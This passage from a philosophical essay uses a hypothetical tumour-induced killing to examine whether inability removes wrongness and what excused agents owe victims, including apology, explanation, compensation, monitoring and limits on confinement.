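Haji's principles could even allow a person to be to blame for an act that was not wrong, the reverse of the standard view. Some philosophers think a person can be to blame only for an act that was in fact wrong, but others require only that he believed it was. Reed believed that killing Cole was wrong. If belief is what matters, he meets this condition for blame even though, by Haji's principles, the shooting was not wrong. He would presumably still be blameless, but because he could not stop, not because the act was permissible.

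### Which sense of "can"?

Haji's whole argument can't show that a tumour is special. If determinism removes all wrongness, Reed did nothing wrong in the malice version either, just as Pereboom's case against blameworthiness applies to healthy killers as well as sick ones. The tumour makes a difference only if there is a sense of "can" in which the malicious Reed could have refrained and the sick Reed could not.

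Haji contrasts a strong sense of "can", which holds the past and the laws of nature fixed, with weaker senses. Dana Nelkin uses one of the weaker senses, and Garrett (2013) quotes her definition in a review of her book *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*. The table applies each sense to Reed.

| What "Reed could refrain" means | Malice | Tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: he might have refrained with exactly the same past and laws | No, if determinism is true | No, if determinism is true |
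| Simple weak: he would have refrained if he had wanted to | Yes | Yes |
| Nelkin: he has the capacities, skills and knowledge he needs, and nothing prevents him from using them | Yes | No, if the tumour blocked them entirely |

The strong sense clears both men, but the simple weak sense clears neither. In his rage Reed wanted to shoot, and his finger would not have moved against his wishes. Only something like Nelkin's sense gives the result the argument about the tumour requires. She does not think determinism alone prevents people from using their capacities.

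Ordinary speech supports a sense of "can" that lies in between, which answers the suspicion that we are choosing a sense to suit the conclusion. In *Obligation and Responsibility*, a review of Haji's book of that name, Pereboom (2024) describes an Italian friend, Mario, who also speaks fluent English. In a New York restaurant with an Italian waiter, Mario orders in English. It seems true to tell him "You could have ordered in Italian!", even if determinism is true. Pereboom concludes that people who say such things do not hold the whole past fixed. But they must hold some of it fixed. When we ask whether Reed could have refrained, we have to leave the tumour in his head, because otherwise we are asking about the healthy Reed.

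### Ability, opportunity and difficulty

Haji distinguishes general from specific abilities. A person who has learned to ride a bicycle keeps the general ability while she is asleep or has no bicycle nearby. Her ability becomes more specific as we add what she needs to ride now, such as a bicycle, time and a clear head. Haji thinks the scale between the two is continuous, and he challenges defenders of a weak "can" to say, without being arbitrary, where on it obligation begins. Pereboom answers with cases. Suppose you have promised to collect a friend from the airport, but your car breaks down five miles away, or you are too drunk to drive. You still have the general ability to drive there, yet you no longer seem obliged to. Obligation therefore depends on a fairly specific ability.

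Reed has the general ability to keep his temper, because he keeps it with the postman and his wife's relations, but that does not show that he could keep it at the moment of the shot. He also had an opportunity to do otherwise in the everyday sense, since nobody was holding him and he could see the door of his own house. Haji, however, thinks an internal obstacle removes an opportunity if it prevents someone from using a skill. A man who finds it extremely hard to put the gun down is still able to do so, and the argument gives no reason to say that he did nothing wrong, though his difficulty bears on how much to blame him.

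So an impairment is not enough to make the argument work, and clinicians mostly report impairments. Pearce (2020), in *The place of free will and agency in psychiatric practice*, writes that most psychiatric disorders impair a person's agency but very few remove it. Pickard (2013), in *Psychopathology and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, criticises philosophers for using addicts, agoraphobics and kleptomaniacs as examples of people with no alternative. She thinks this picture of irresistible desire is false, and she cites the standard clinical treatment of such disorders as evidence. Both papers discuss psychiatric patients, and a tumour might destroy more of a person's control than an addiction does, but nobody should assume that it has.

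Whether addiction is compulsive depends on what "compulsion" means. Aristotle's example was a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to what happens. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) denies that addiction is compulsive in this sense, because most researchers agree that addicted people can sometimes resist, may cut down for a while in response to threats or rewards, and often choose when to use. The article defends another sense, motivational compulsion, which concerns the person's wanting. Reed's seizure is a compulsion in Aristotle's sense. His rage, at its worst, is a motivational compulsion, and it is less clear that someone in that state cannot stop.

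The American Psychiatric Association doubted that there was a reliable test of whether a person could have resisted an impulse. After a jury acquitted the man who shot President Reagan, it said in a statement quoted by Donohue, Arya and colleagues that the line between an irresistible impulse and one that the person did not resist is "probably no sharper than that between twilight and dusk". Clinicians still have to draw that line. In a case on the medical website MDedge, a man called Mr B killed his wife because he believed he had to do it before sunrise to prevent damnation. The discussion presents this deadline, and his earlier search for other solutions with clergy and his mother-in-law, as signs of an irresistible impulse. They are signs of great pressure, but his search for other solutions shows that he could put off acting, and the deadline gave him a reason to kill, however irrational,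 which is different from losing control.

Better evidence would come from what Reed did in similar rages. If he had attacked people in front of a policeman, or with his own child in the line of fire, and had never held back, the claim that he could not stop would be hard to reject. The case would be stronger still if he regained control after surgery. A single occasion on which he felt the same rage and walked away would be strong evidence against it. Whitman had held back for months. He may have found it very difficult to control himself, but the evidence hardly shows that he was unable to, so the argument gives no good reason to deny that his killings were wrong.

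Horror can bias this judgement in the other direction. *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?* (Morris 2023) describes experiments in which people ascribed more free will to someone who had acted immorally than to someone whose behaviour was neutral. The psychologists who ran them think people do this to justify their wish to punish. Someone appalled by Cole's death may therefore be too quick to say that Reed could have stopped.

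Haji relates every obligation to two times, when a person has it and when he has to act on it. At three in the afternoon, with the gun in his hand, Reed may be unable to refrain. At nine that morning he could still make sure he would not shoot Cole, by giving the gun to his wife. If he knew enough about his rages, he had an obligation at nine not to shoot Cole at three, and he broke it by shooting him. This is a better result than saying that he did wrong only by keeping a gun in the hall, and it is compatible with "ought implies can". It does not show that Reed did wrong if he had no warning.

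### Elzein on fulfilled and unfulfilled duties

In *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, Elzein (2020) argues that "ought implies can" does not support Haji's conclusion that determinism would remove all obligations. Suppose nobody can do anything except what they actually do. A father who lets his child go hungry could not have fed her, so by "ought implies can" he had no obligation to feed her. But a father who does feed his child can do so, and the principle gives no reason to deny that he was obliged to. Under determinism, the principle therefore rules out only unfulfilled obligations.

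To remove fulfilled obligations, Haji needs another principle, "ought implies able not to", on which a person is obliged to do something only if he can also refrain from doing it. Haji thinks the two principles belong together because obligation requires freedom in both directions. Elzein thinks "ought implies can" is attractive simply because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible. It is not unreasonable to demand what someone will inevitably do anyway. She says that she could not bring herself to saw off a healthy child's arms for money. She deserves no special credit for that, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has no obligation to refrain.

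The gap she found also seems to affect Haji's 2021 version. Haji says that if nobody can avoid what they do, nothing can be impermissible. But this covers only the acts people perform, not those they leave undone, which they have plainly avoided. So it may still be impermissible for the good father to starve his child.

Elzein also doubts that the weaker conclusion would matter much in practice. In her example, Ada is alone with her rich uncle when he collapses. She will inherit everything if he dies before he can change his will in favour of his small children. If determinism is true and Ada walks away, it will turn out that she had no duty to call an ambulance. But her reasons for calling one are his life and his children's future, and those are the same whether or not she turns out to have had a duty. Until she decides, she has no grounds for thinking that she cannot call. Similarly, a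 man who feels a rage coming on does not know that he will fail to control it, and he has every reason to try.

None of this lets us keep the judgement that Reed's shooting was wrong. Elzein grants, for the sake of argument, that "ought implies can" is true and that wrongness depends on obligation. If Reed could not refrain, any obligation to refrain would have been one he did not and could not fulfil, and the more widely accepted principle rules out such obligations.

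### Nelkin on good and bad acts

Nelkin draws a similar distinction about responsibility. She holds that a person is responsible for an act if he was able, when he did it, to act rightly and for good reasons. A person is therefore responsible for doing wrong only if he could have done otherwise, but he can be responsible for doing a good thing for good reasons even if he could not. People admire firefighters who "had to" run into a burning house. It seems unfair to punish a man for what he could not help, but not unfair to reward him for it.

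Garrett thinks this needs more support. He points out that people admire all sorts of strange things, and that Nelkin still has to explain why it would be a mistake to require alternatives for praise as well. Pereboom, in *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, a review of an earlier book by Haji, shares Nelkin's view that people can be obliged to do what they cannot help doing. But when he put the question to a class of 70 undergraduates, most agreed with Haji that this is impossible.

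The dispute is about good acts, and Reed's was terrible. Nelkin and Haji both hold that his act was wrong only if he was able to refrain. On Nelkin's account of ability, a tumour could take that ability away, while determinism does not. Her theory therefore best fits the argument that a disease can cancel wrongness, provided that the disease made it impossible to refrain.

### Doubts about the principle itself

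Some philosophers question the principle that "ought implies can", though it is often treated as obvious. Martin (2009), in *Ought but Cannot*, finds gaps in arguments for it from the use of "ought" in deliberation and commands, and from formal logic. Bradley, in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, argues that the meaning of "ought" varies with context, so the principle can seem compelling yet be false in many contexts. If Bradley is right, a friend standing beside Reed might use the word differently from Cole's widow looking back years later. The friend is telling Reed what to do, and it is useless to tell him to do the impossible, while the widow is comparing what he did with what Cole had a right to expect.

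Experiments on ordinary speakers have not settled the matter. In two studies that Morris reports, people said that someone had an obligation he could not fulfil. Miklos Kurthy and colleagues thought the wording was ambiguous, so they ran a clearer version of one of the studies and got the opposite result. Their participants mostly judged in line with "ought implies can", at least when the person had not brought the inability on himself. Reed did not bring his tumour on himself, so ordinary usage probably favours the argument in his case.

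### Wrong without "ought"

Pereboom accepts that an "ought" directing someone to do a particular thing at a particular time implies that he can do it. He instead rejects the argument's first step, that an act is wrong only if the person ought not to do it. He thinks it plausible that a psychopathic serial killer's murders are wrong "in some sense" even if the killer cannot do otherwise and so has no obligation to stop. In an example that Morris quotes, someone tells a man that he ought not to abuse an animal, then learns that the man has a psychological condition that makes the abuse irresistible. Pereboom feels a strong pull to withdraw the "ought", but very little to deny that the abuse is wrong.

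Pereboom also keeps a kind of "ought". When people say that Larry ought to win the lottery after all his bad luck, they mean that this would be a good thing, and they aren't giving Larry an order. Pereboom thinks we can use "ought" in the same way to recommend the best future act, as long as, for all we know, the person might do it. Reed's wife could tell him at breakfast that he ought to keep his temper with Cole, and her advice would have been sensible even if he then lost his temper because he was unable to keep it.

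Morris objects that Pereboom's view changes what "right" and "wrong" mean. Pereboom has compared the moral worth that people have on his view to the value of "an automobile or a work of art". Most people who say that a man did wrong mean, among other things, that he is to blame and ought not to have done it. Pereboom criticises philosophers who redefine "free will" to exclude deserving blame, because they will confuse their audience. Morris thinks that Pereboom's use of "wrong" is open to the same criticism, and that he must either accept both redefinitions or stop talking about right and wrong.

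This is a fair complaint against someone who thinks, as Pereboom does, that nobody ever deserves blame. It is much weaker against the standard view of excuses, on which wrongdoers usually deserve blame and excuses are exceptions. Morris's evidence also doesn't establish his claim about meaning. It shows that people who judge an act immoral tend to want to blame and punish, but someone can want to blame most wrongdoers and still think that a few have an excuse. The New York patient whose surgeon had dementia could presumably accept that some do.

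Still, a defender of the standard view has to say what "wrong" means, if not "you ought to have refrained, and you could have". For Kelly, a wrong act breaks a standard that people could justify to everyone it affects. For Mason, it breaks a standard that anyone without an excuse would deserve blame for breaking. Neither meaning depends on what Reed could do at that moment, so someone who accepts either can keep "ought implies can" for advice and orders and still call the shooting wrong.

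### Bears and infants

Suppose that Cole had been killed by a bear, or by a two-year-old who had found Reed's gun. Either death would be terrible, but few people would say that the bear or the child had acted wrongly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* observes that we often praise a loyal pet, as we praise a building, although we could not blame either. If we don't call the bear's act wrong because the bear could not help what it did, we should not call Reed's act wrong either.

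The reason the bear and the toddler did nothing wrong in killing Cole is probably that they had no grasp of why it mattered, so nobody could make a moral demand of them. They did have alternatives, since the bear might well have wandered off and the toddler might have dropped the gun. Being unable to understand a demand is different from being unable to meet it, so the bear's case does not support the claim that an act is wrong only if the person can avoid it.

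A severely ill adult may or may not be like the bear in this way. A patient with advanced dementia who hits a nurse, and no longer understands that she can be hurt, is close to the two-year-old, and it would be natural to say he hurt her but odd to say he wronged her. The man with the tumour is much nearer to an ordinary wrongdoer. He knew who Cole was, knew that killing is wrong and had lived by that rule for decades. If surgeons cure him, he will be able to see what he did as a killing and not just as something that happened. The bear never will, and the child will learn only from other people that it happened. Reed, who is deluded, falls between the dementia patient and the man with the tumour. He fully understands moral demands but is mistaken about whether one applies, because he thinks he is fighting off a murderer.

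This leaves open that a disease could keep a person's acts from being wrong by destroying his moral understanding altogether. This would be because moral requirements no longer applied to him, which is Mason's idea of exemption, and not because he could not have done otherwise on a particular occasion.

### What remains if wrongness goes

Someone who accepts the whole argument can still say that Cole's death was bad, that the way he died was atrocious, and that Reed's desire to kill him was ugly. They can also say that it would have been far better if Reed had stayed indoors, and that Cole ought to be alive, in the sense in which Larry ought to win the lottery. Haji himself thinks that "good" and "bad" may still apply where "right", "wrong" and "obligatory" do not.

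The phrase "a violation of Cole's rights" is harder to keep. Haji describes a common view that one person has a right against another only if the other has a duty to him. On this view, if the tumour cancelled Reed's duty not to shoot, Cole had no right against Reed not to be shot, and Reed violated no right by shooting him. Nelkin, in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, raises this problem for Pereboom, who wants to keep rights even if determinism removes all duties. She suggests that a right might require only possible duties, not actual ones. If Cole were the last man on earth, he would still have a right to life, because anyone who turned up would have a duty to respect it. On that reading, Cole kept his right when Reed shot him, and everyone capable of respecting it had a duty to do so. But Reed was not capable of respecting it at that moment, so it is doubtful that he could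 have violated it.

Pereboom's alternative is to count respect for rights among the good consequences that a moral theory recommends. The shooting would then be bad partly because it violated Cole's rights. Nelkin objects that this turns a rule against violating rights into a recommendation to bring about as few violations as possible, which someone could in principle follow by violating one right to prevent two other violations.

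Both sides agree that a man who truly could not stop does not deserve blame, so calling the shooting "wrong" rather than "terrible" makes no difference to whether Reed deserves it. It does affect what Cole's widow can truthfully say. If the shooting was wrong, she can say that Reed did to her husband what nobody was entitled to do. If it was amoral, her husband died in something like an accident, even though Reed hated him, took aim and fired.

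The choice also affects what we need to know before we can judge an act. On the standard view, witnesses to the shooting can tell that it was wrong, and doctors can help to decide later how far Reed was to blame. If wrongness depends on whether he could have refrained, nobody can say whether the killing was wrong until someone establishes that he could or could not, and clinicians can seldom do so even when the patient is alive to be examined. This is a practical reason to prefer the standard view, but it does not refute the argument, because the truth about an act may be hard to discover. The better objections are that real tumours rarely make restraint impossible, and that "wrong" can describe how the agent treated the victim without requiring him to do something he could not do.

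## What is owed, and what may be done, when no one is to blame?

On the standard view, a tumour can excuse Reed even though the killing was wrong. Someone may also be blameworthy for an act that isn't wrong. Suppose a healthy Reed, who hates Cole, stirs what he thinks is rat poison into Cole's tea, but it is sugar. Reed seems about as blameworthy as a successful poisoner, although he did Cole no harm.

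### Blame without a wrong act

Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, holds that responsibility depends only on the agent's state of mind at the time, including what he ought to have believed, while rightness and wrongness depend on facts outside his mind. On this view, Reed can deserve blame for giving Cole sugar although the act was not wrong, because he ought to have believed that it was. Khoury also concludes that nobody is responsible for the consequences of what they do, so Reed would deserve no more blame if the tin had held poison and Cole had died. Cushman's participants, however, blamed people more when harm occurred.

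In *Blameworthiness Implies 'Ought not'*, Chevarie-Cossette (2024) argues that a person is blameworthy for an act only if they ought not to have done it. He points out that it would be very odd to tell someone that they did everything they had to do and that you blame them for it. The principle also explains why a justification works as a defence. If people could be to blame for acting rightly, someone who proved they had acted rightly would still have to prove they were blameless.

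Chevarie-Cossette considers an apparent counterexample like the sugar case, in which a husband gives his wife a cure that he believes is poison. He replies that the husband ought not to have done this, given his evidence, and that this is the "ought" that matters for blame. He and Khoury therefore both blame the poisoner, but they disagree about whether wrongness depends on the facts or on the evidence, as people do over the reloaded gun. They also disagree about luck. Chevarie-Cossette accepts that two people with the same thoughts may be to blame for different things if, for example, both believe they are breaking a promise but only one of them actually made it.

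Suppose instead that an illness gives Reed the delusion that sugar is deadly, and he gives Cole sugar to kill him. His evidence does not support the belief, so it is less clear that he ought not to have given Cole the sugar. But he was trying to kill Cole, and Chevarie-Cossette thinks that people ought not even to try to hurt others. The attempt was therefore wrong, and whether Reed is to blame for it depends on what else the illness did to him.

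### Harm without fault

Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone may regret the child's death, but the driver will also regret what he did and wish he had acted differently. Williams called this agent-regret. Tannenbaum's *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame* (2018) argues that it is a feeling of real moral responsibility. The driver did nothing wrong and deserves no blame, but he in particular owes someone amends.

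One of her cases is real. Darin Strauss was driving carefully, within the speed limit, when a girl from his school suddenly turned her bicycle into his lane, and he hit and killed her. Her parents at first told him he was not to blame, but later sued him. He suffered for decades. Tannenbaum reports research suggesting that drivers who harm somebody without being at fault are more likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder than those who are at fault.

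Tannenbaum explains how Strauss's driving failed by comparing it to a tennis shot. A player chooses a sensible shot and hits it as she means to, but an unpredictable gust carries the ball out. Her decision was faultless, but the shot failed, and a different one would have landed in. Similarly, morality requires every driver to aim at not hurting anyone, and Strauss failed to achieve this, though he would have succeeded on another road. The comparison shows that an act can fail without fault, but the tennis player owes nobody anything for the lost point. Tannenbaum's example of Mary is a better argument that something is owed. Mary promises to fetch a neighbour from the airport and sets out in good time, but she forgets about some roadworks and arrives too late. Even if a friend has already explained what happened, Mary still has to apologise herself. If she had owed the neighbour only an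 honest attempt, she would have nothing to apologise for.

In the unloaded gun version, Reed is like Strauss. The tumour version fits Tannenbaum's account less neatly, because her blameless agents all care about other people as they should, and Reed meant to kill. But if a careful driver has something to make up for, it would be strange if a man who took aim did not. The seizure version differs from both because Reed did not act. *No Such Thing as Accident* argues that whoever is causally responsible for a harm is also morally responsible for it, even without fault. That would make Reed morally responsible for the harm caused by a muscle spasm, which is hard to accept.

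Philosophers usually treat "blameworthy" and "culpable" as equivalent, but Hankins (2021), in *Blameworthiness Without Culpability*, argues that people can be blameworthy for accidents simply because of their part in them. In his example, Joe is backing slowly out of his drive when his neighbour's dog, which has never escaped before, jumps the fence and runs behind the car. Joe is not at fault, but he should apologise. He should say he is sorry that he hit the dog, not just that it was hurt, as a bystander might. Hankins calls this associative responsibility, meaning responsibility for things we are connected with by circumstance, through no fault of our own.

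Hankins says that Joe owes the apology because his neighbour blames him, and that her blame is appropriate although her anger and resentment are not. Scanlon would say that this is not moral blame without a judgement of wrongdoing. Hankins is persuasive about the apology, but it is less clear why we should call Joe blameworthy, since his neighbour has no complaint about how he behaved. The word matters more if people use it to justify punishment. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) argues that relationships can make someone blameworthy without fault, and that some such people deserve prosecution and punishment, but nothing about Joe's apology supports that conclusion.

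### What a recovered patient owes

Suppose that Reed, in the tumour version, had a full excuse, that surgeons have removed the tumour, and that he remembers shooting Cole.

Reed owes Cole's widow an apology, and nobody else can make it for him. Murphy and Washington describe Kozuch and McKenna's idea of a "moral residue", the obligations that remain after someone is excused. Someone who can't keep a promise because he has food poisoning should still send word if he can. Reed need not admit fault when he apologises. He can say that he shot Cole, that he meant to, and that Cole had done nothing to deserve it. If he said only that he was sorry for her loss, he would sound like a bystander. He would be asking her to consider his position before he had considered hers if he began with the scan. Adam Smith, whom Hankins quotes, said that people regard failing to apologise even for an accidental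 injury as "the highest brutality".

One objection is that the man who apologises is not really the man who fired. In a 2013 paper summarised on PhilPeople, Khoury argues that whether someone is later responsible for an act depends on their psychological connections with the person who acted, not just on being the same person. The operation may have broken some of those connections, since Reed no longer has the rages. But he still has the memory, the old quarrel about the wall and nearly all of his character. Even if he has less to answer for than he had on the day, he is much better placed than anyone else to speak about the killing.

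Tannenbaum raises a different difficulty for the standard view. She holds that feeling guilty is believing that one did wrong, and that guilt is a way of blaming oneself. If so, that view seems to imply that Reed should blame himself for something he is not to blame for. A defender can reply that guilt also includes the thought that one was at fault, or deserves to feel bad, and that Reed can believe he did something terrible and wrong without having that thought. His friends may be tempted to tell him he has nothing to answer for. Tannenbaum suspects that such reassurance sometimes fails with soldiers because they know it is untrue, though she calls this extremely speculative.

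Reed should not expect the apology to help him. Hankins cites experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Verena Utikal in which apologising for a clearly intentional offence often led to more punishment. The widow may also refuse to hear it. A letter through her lawyer may be better than a visit to her home.

Reed owes the family an **explanation** for a different reason. Chevarie-Cossette distinguishes denying that one broke a moral rule from justifying or excusing the breach. Someone who has broken a rule has to answer for it, even if he turns out to be blameless. Chevarie-Cossette gives the example of a mine manager who knows that 100 miners are in one of two shafts but not which. If she does nothing, water will partly flood both shafts and severely injure ten miners. If she blocks the right shaft, she saves everyone, and if she blocks the wrong one, they all drown. She is right to do nothing,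 since guessing would carry an even chance of 100 deaths, but she should still be ready to explain herself to the ten injured miners.

Hankins describes a boy who slips beside a neighbour's swimming pool and bumps his head. The neighbour watches him for hours and he seems well, but he suddenly collapses and dies. His mother may ask why she did not take him to hospital at once, although the answer will clear the neighbour. Reed's explanation has to do more than the neighbour's, because Cole's family does not yet know whether Reed was at fault. Cole's widow may ask when the rages began, whether anyone warned Reed, and why there was a loaded gun in the hall. Reed should answer as fully as he can, even when the answers count against him. He owes this to the family and the authorities, but not to the newspapers.

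The case for **compensation** from Reed himself is weaker. Hankins thinks that Joe's neighbour should not expect him to pay for her dog's operation, since the dog got out of her yard and Joe did nothing wrong. But Cole was in his own garden and did nothing to cause the danger, so his widow has a strong claim that somebody should help replace his income. It is less obvious that the money must come from Reed, since money, unlike an apology, would help her just as much if someone else provided it. Tannenbaum notes that the law's reasons for making faultless people pay seem to be practical, such as encouraging extra care or putting the cost on whoever can best absorb it. Nobody can take care not to get a tumour, and an insurer or a public fund can absorb the cost better than a sick man. If neither exists and Reed is comfortably off, he should pay, because otherwise Cole's widow would bear the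 whole loss that Reed caused.

### The risk of a relapse

**Medical monitoring** is owed mainly to the people Reed might hurt next, and it depends on what he knows now. He did not know he had a tumour before the killing, but since the operation he has known what it did to him, and his doctors can tell him how likely it is to return. The Virginia schoolteacher likewise knew what his tumour had done to him by the time it partly grew back, though not when he approached his stepdaughter.

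Tannenbaum's discussion of forgetting is a good guide to how much precaution such knowledge demands. She thinks people need a backup plan for rare lapses when a life is at stake, but not when little is. She describes a father who forgot that his sleeping son was in the car, went to work and came back to find him dead. His habit of fetching his briefcase from the boot would normally have made him look at the child seat, but he was exhausted and had stopped taking the briefcase to and from work. She does not think he did wrong or deserves blame, since he had the backup plan he should have had, even though it failed.

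A great deal is at stake in Reed's case and a scan takes him an afternoon, so he should have the scans, get rid of his guns and tell his wife which changes to look for. He should make these arrangements while he is well, because a returning tumour may destroy his ability to notice that anything is wrong, as the schoolteacher's seems to have done. He would therefore be unwise to promise only that he will see a doctor if he feels angry. He could ask the clinic to ring his wife if he misses an appointment, and agree in advance that she may take his car keys. He may reasonably refuse another brain operation if it carries serious risks, but he then has more reason to accept other restrictions.

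Suppose Reed skips two scans because he feels well, and buys another gun. The tumour grows back, and in a rage he cannot control he shoots Cole's brother. He is culpable for skipping the scans and buying the gun, and on the tracing view he may be culpable for the shooting too. Goodrich considers a related problem, in which someone culpably leaves himself ignorant and later does wrong without realising it, and argues that he can be culpable to some degree for the later act, but not necessarily fully. Critics ask why being to blame for the earlier act should make someone to blame for the later one.

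The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another debate, about whether people are responsible for consequences they did not foresee. That debate matters less for Reed's second killing, because by then he knew what his tumour could make him do. If he had attended every scan and a radiologist had missed the new growth, he would be no more to blame for the second killing than for the first.

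### Treatment, supervision and confinement

Other people need not wait for Reed to do his duty, and may keep away from him. Kelly mentions responses to wrongdoing that aren't retributive, such as asking for an explanation, changing one's expectations or breaking off a relationship. Cole's widow may do all of these without deciding whether Reed deserves blame. The state needs a better reason to act against Reed, because it can do much more to him.

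Pereboom compares confining dangerous offenders to quarantine. Health authorities may isolate someone who carries a deadly infectious disease, although he is not to blame for catching it, because other people have a right to protection. A dangerous offender may be no more to blame for his condition, and he too threatens people's lives, so the state may confine him for the same reason. Pereboom thinks that nobody deserves blame, and Caruso reports his claim that a "workable system of dealing with criminal behavior" is still possible without it. Caruso has since developed the comparison into a wider public health approach, which stresses preventing crime by dealing with its social causes. People who think that most murderers deserve punishment can also use the argument for Reed, because they still need a reason to confine a murderer who doesn't deserve it.

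The comparison also limits what the state may do. Nobody quarantines people for a cold, so a minor threat would not justify confinement. The authorities may not keep a carrier isolated when regular tests would protect others equally well, or after he has recovered. They should try to cure him, and since he gives up his freedom for other people's safety, they owe him decent conditions in confinement. The Swiss patient with the glioblastoma, whom the staff could not place in a more suitable unit, had a fair complaint on this ground.

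| Person | Deserves blame for past harm? | Danger now | What the quarantine argument allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed, after successful surgery | No | Low while scans are clear | Scans and a ban on guns |
| Reed, with an inoperable tumour and continuing rages | No | High | Confinement while the danger lasts |
| A man with the same tumour who has hurt nobody | There is none | Unknown, probably low | An offer of treatment and advice |
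| A healthy man who murdered his only enemy | Yes, unless Pereboom is right | Very low | Little or nothing |

The last row is awkward for Pereboom, because most people would want to do something to the murderer. Someone who believes in desert can support punishing him and keep the quarantine argument for patients like Reed. The second row should worry everybody, because confinement based on danger may last for life, as it would for a blameless man whose tumour cannot be removed, whereas a sentence that fits a person's guilt ends. Such confinement therefore needs regular reviews by someone independent, and the authorities should have to show that the person is still dangerous.

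A common objection is that quarantine permits detaining people who have done nothing. Carriers can be quarantined before they infect anybody, so it seems the state could lock up the man in the third row as soon as a scan revealed his tumour. Suppose again that 100 in every million people with some tumour commit a serious assault each year. To prevent those assaults by confinement, the state would have to lock up 9,999 people who would have assaulted nobody for every one who would have. That ratio counts heavily against detention, as does the fact that nobody knows the real risk for any brain tumour. A defender of quarantine can add that treatment and scans restrict people far less than detention does.

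This reply depends on our not knowing who the 100 are. If doctors could one day identify them with near certainty, the argument would seem to allow detaining them before they did anything. Pereboom could accept this, since we already accept quarantine for a deadly virus. But a carrier infects people by breathing, whereas most people with a tumour can still decide not to attack anyone, and locking them up in advance treats them as though they could not. If a man has lost control entirely, this difference disappears, and detaining him before he hurts somebody is much easier to defend. In practice a past attack is usually the best evidence that someone has lost control, which is a reason to treat Reed differently from the man in the third row even if neither is guilty of anything.

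Compulsory treatment needs a stronger justification than confinement, because an operation on the brain may change the person it is supposed to help. If Reed understands the choice and refuses surgery, the state may have grounds to confine him, but not to operate. Refusing surgery is also weak evidence that someone is dangerous. Weinstein refused to let surgeons drain his cyst and was not violent in prison.

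### Responsibility without blame in the clinic

Confinement and scans help control a patient, but doctors and nurses also have to live with him and help him change. Murphy and Washington describe Pickard's account of how clinicians do this with patients who have personality disorders, who may bully and manipulate those who care for them. The staff assume that these patients, unlike people in a psychosis, mostly know what they are doing. Blaming the patients makes them worse, but treating them as helpless gives them no reason to take part in changing themselves.

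Pickard proposes that clinicians hold patients responsible without blaming them. They ask a patient to own what he did, make amends and learn other ways of behaving. They may still judge that he is blameworthy, but they hold back the anger and resentment that people usually feel entitled to, partly by keeping his history in mind.

Daphne Brandenburg thinks clinicians respond to abilities that the patient has only in part, and try to develop them. She calls this the nurturing stance. Murphy and Washington use her idea to answer the objection that the staff are only blaming patients a little less because of a partial excuse. The point of holding the patient responsible is to affect what he does next, rather than to assess what he did.

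Tannenbaum objects that Pickard's account does not cover careful drivers. For Pickard, being responsible means knowing what one is doing and choosing to do it, and Strauss did not know that he was about to kill anyone. Reed did know, but if he could not control his rages, therapy would not have taught him to. Pickard's method is more useful after the operation, when Reed can control whether he attends his scans. If he misses one, his doctor can, without being angry with him, tell him plainly that he has put his neighbours at risk, ask what went wrong and book another for the next morning.
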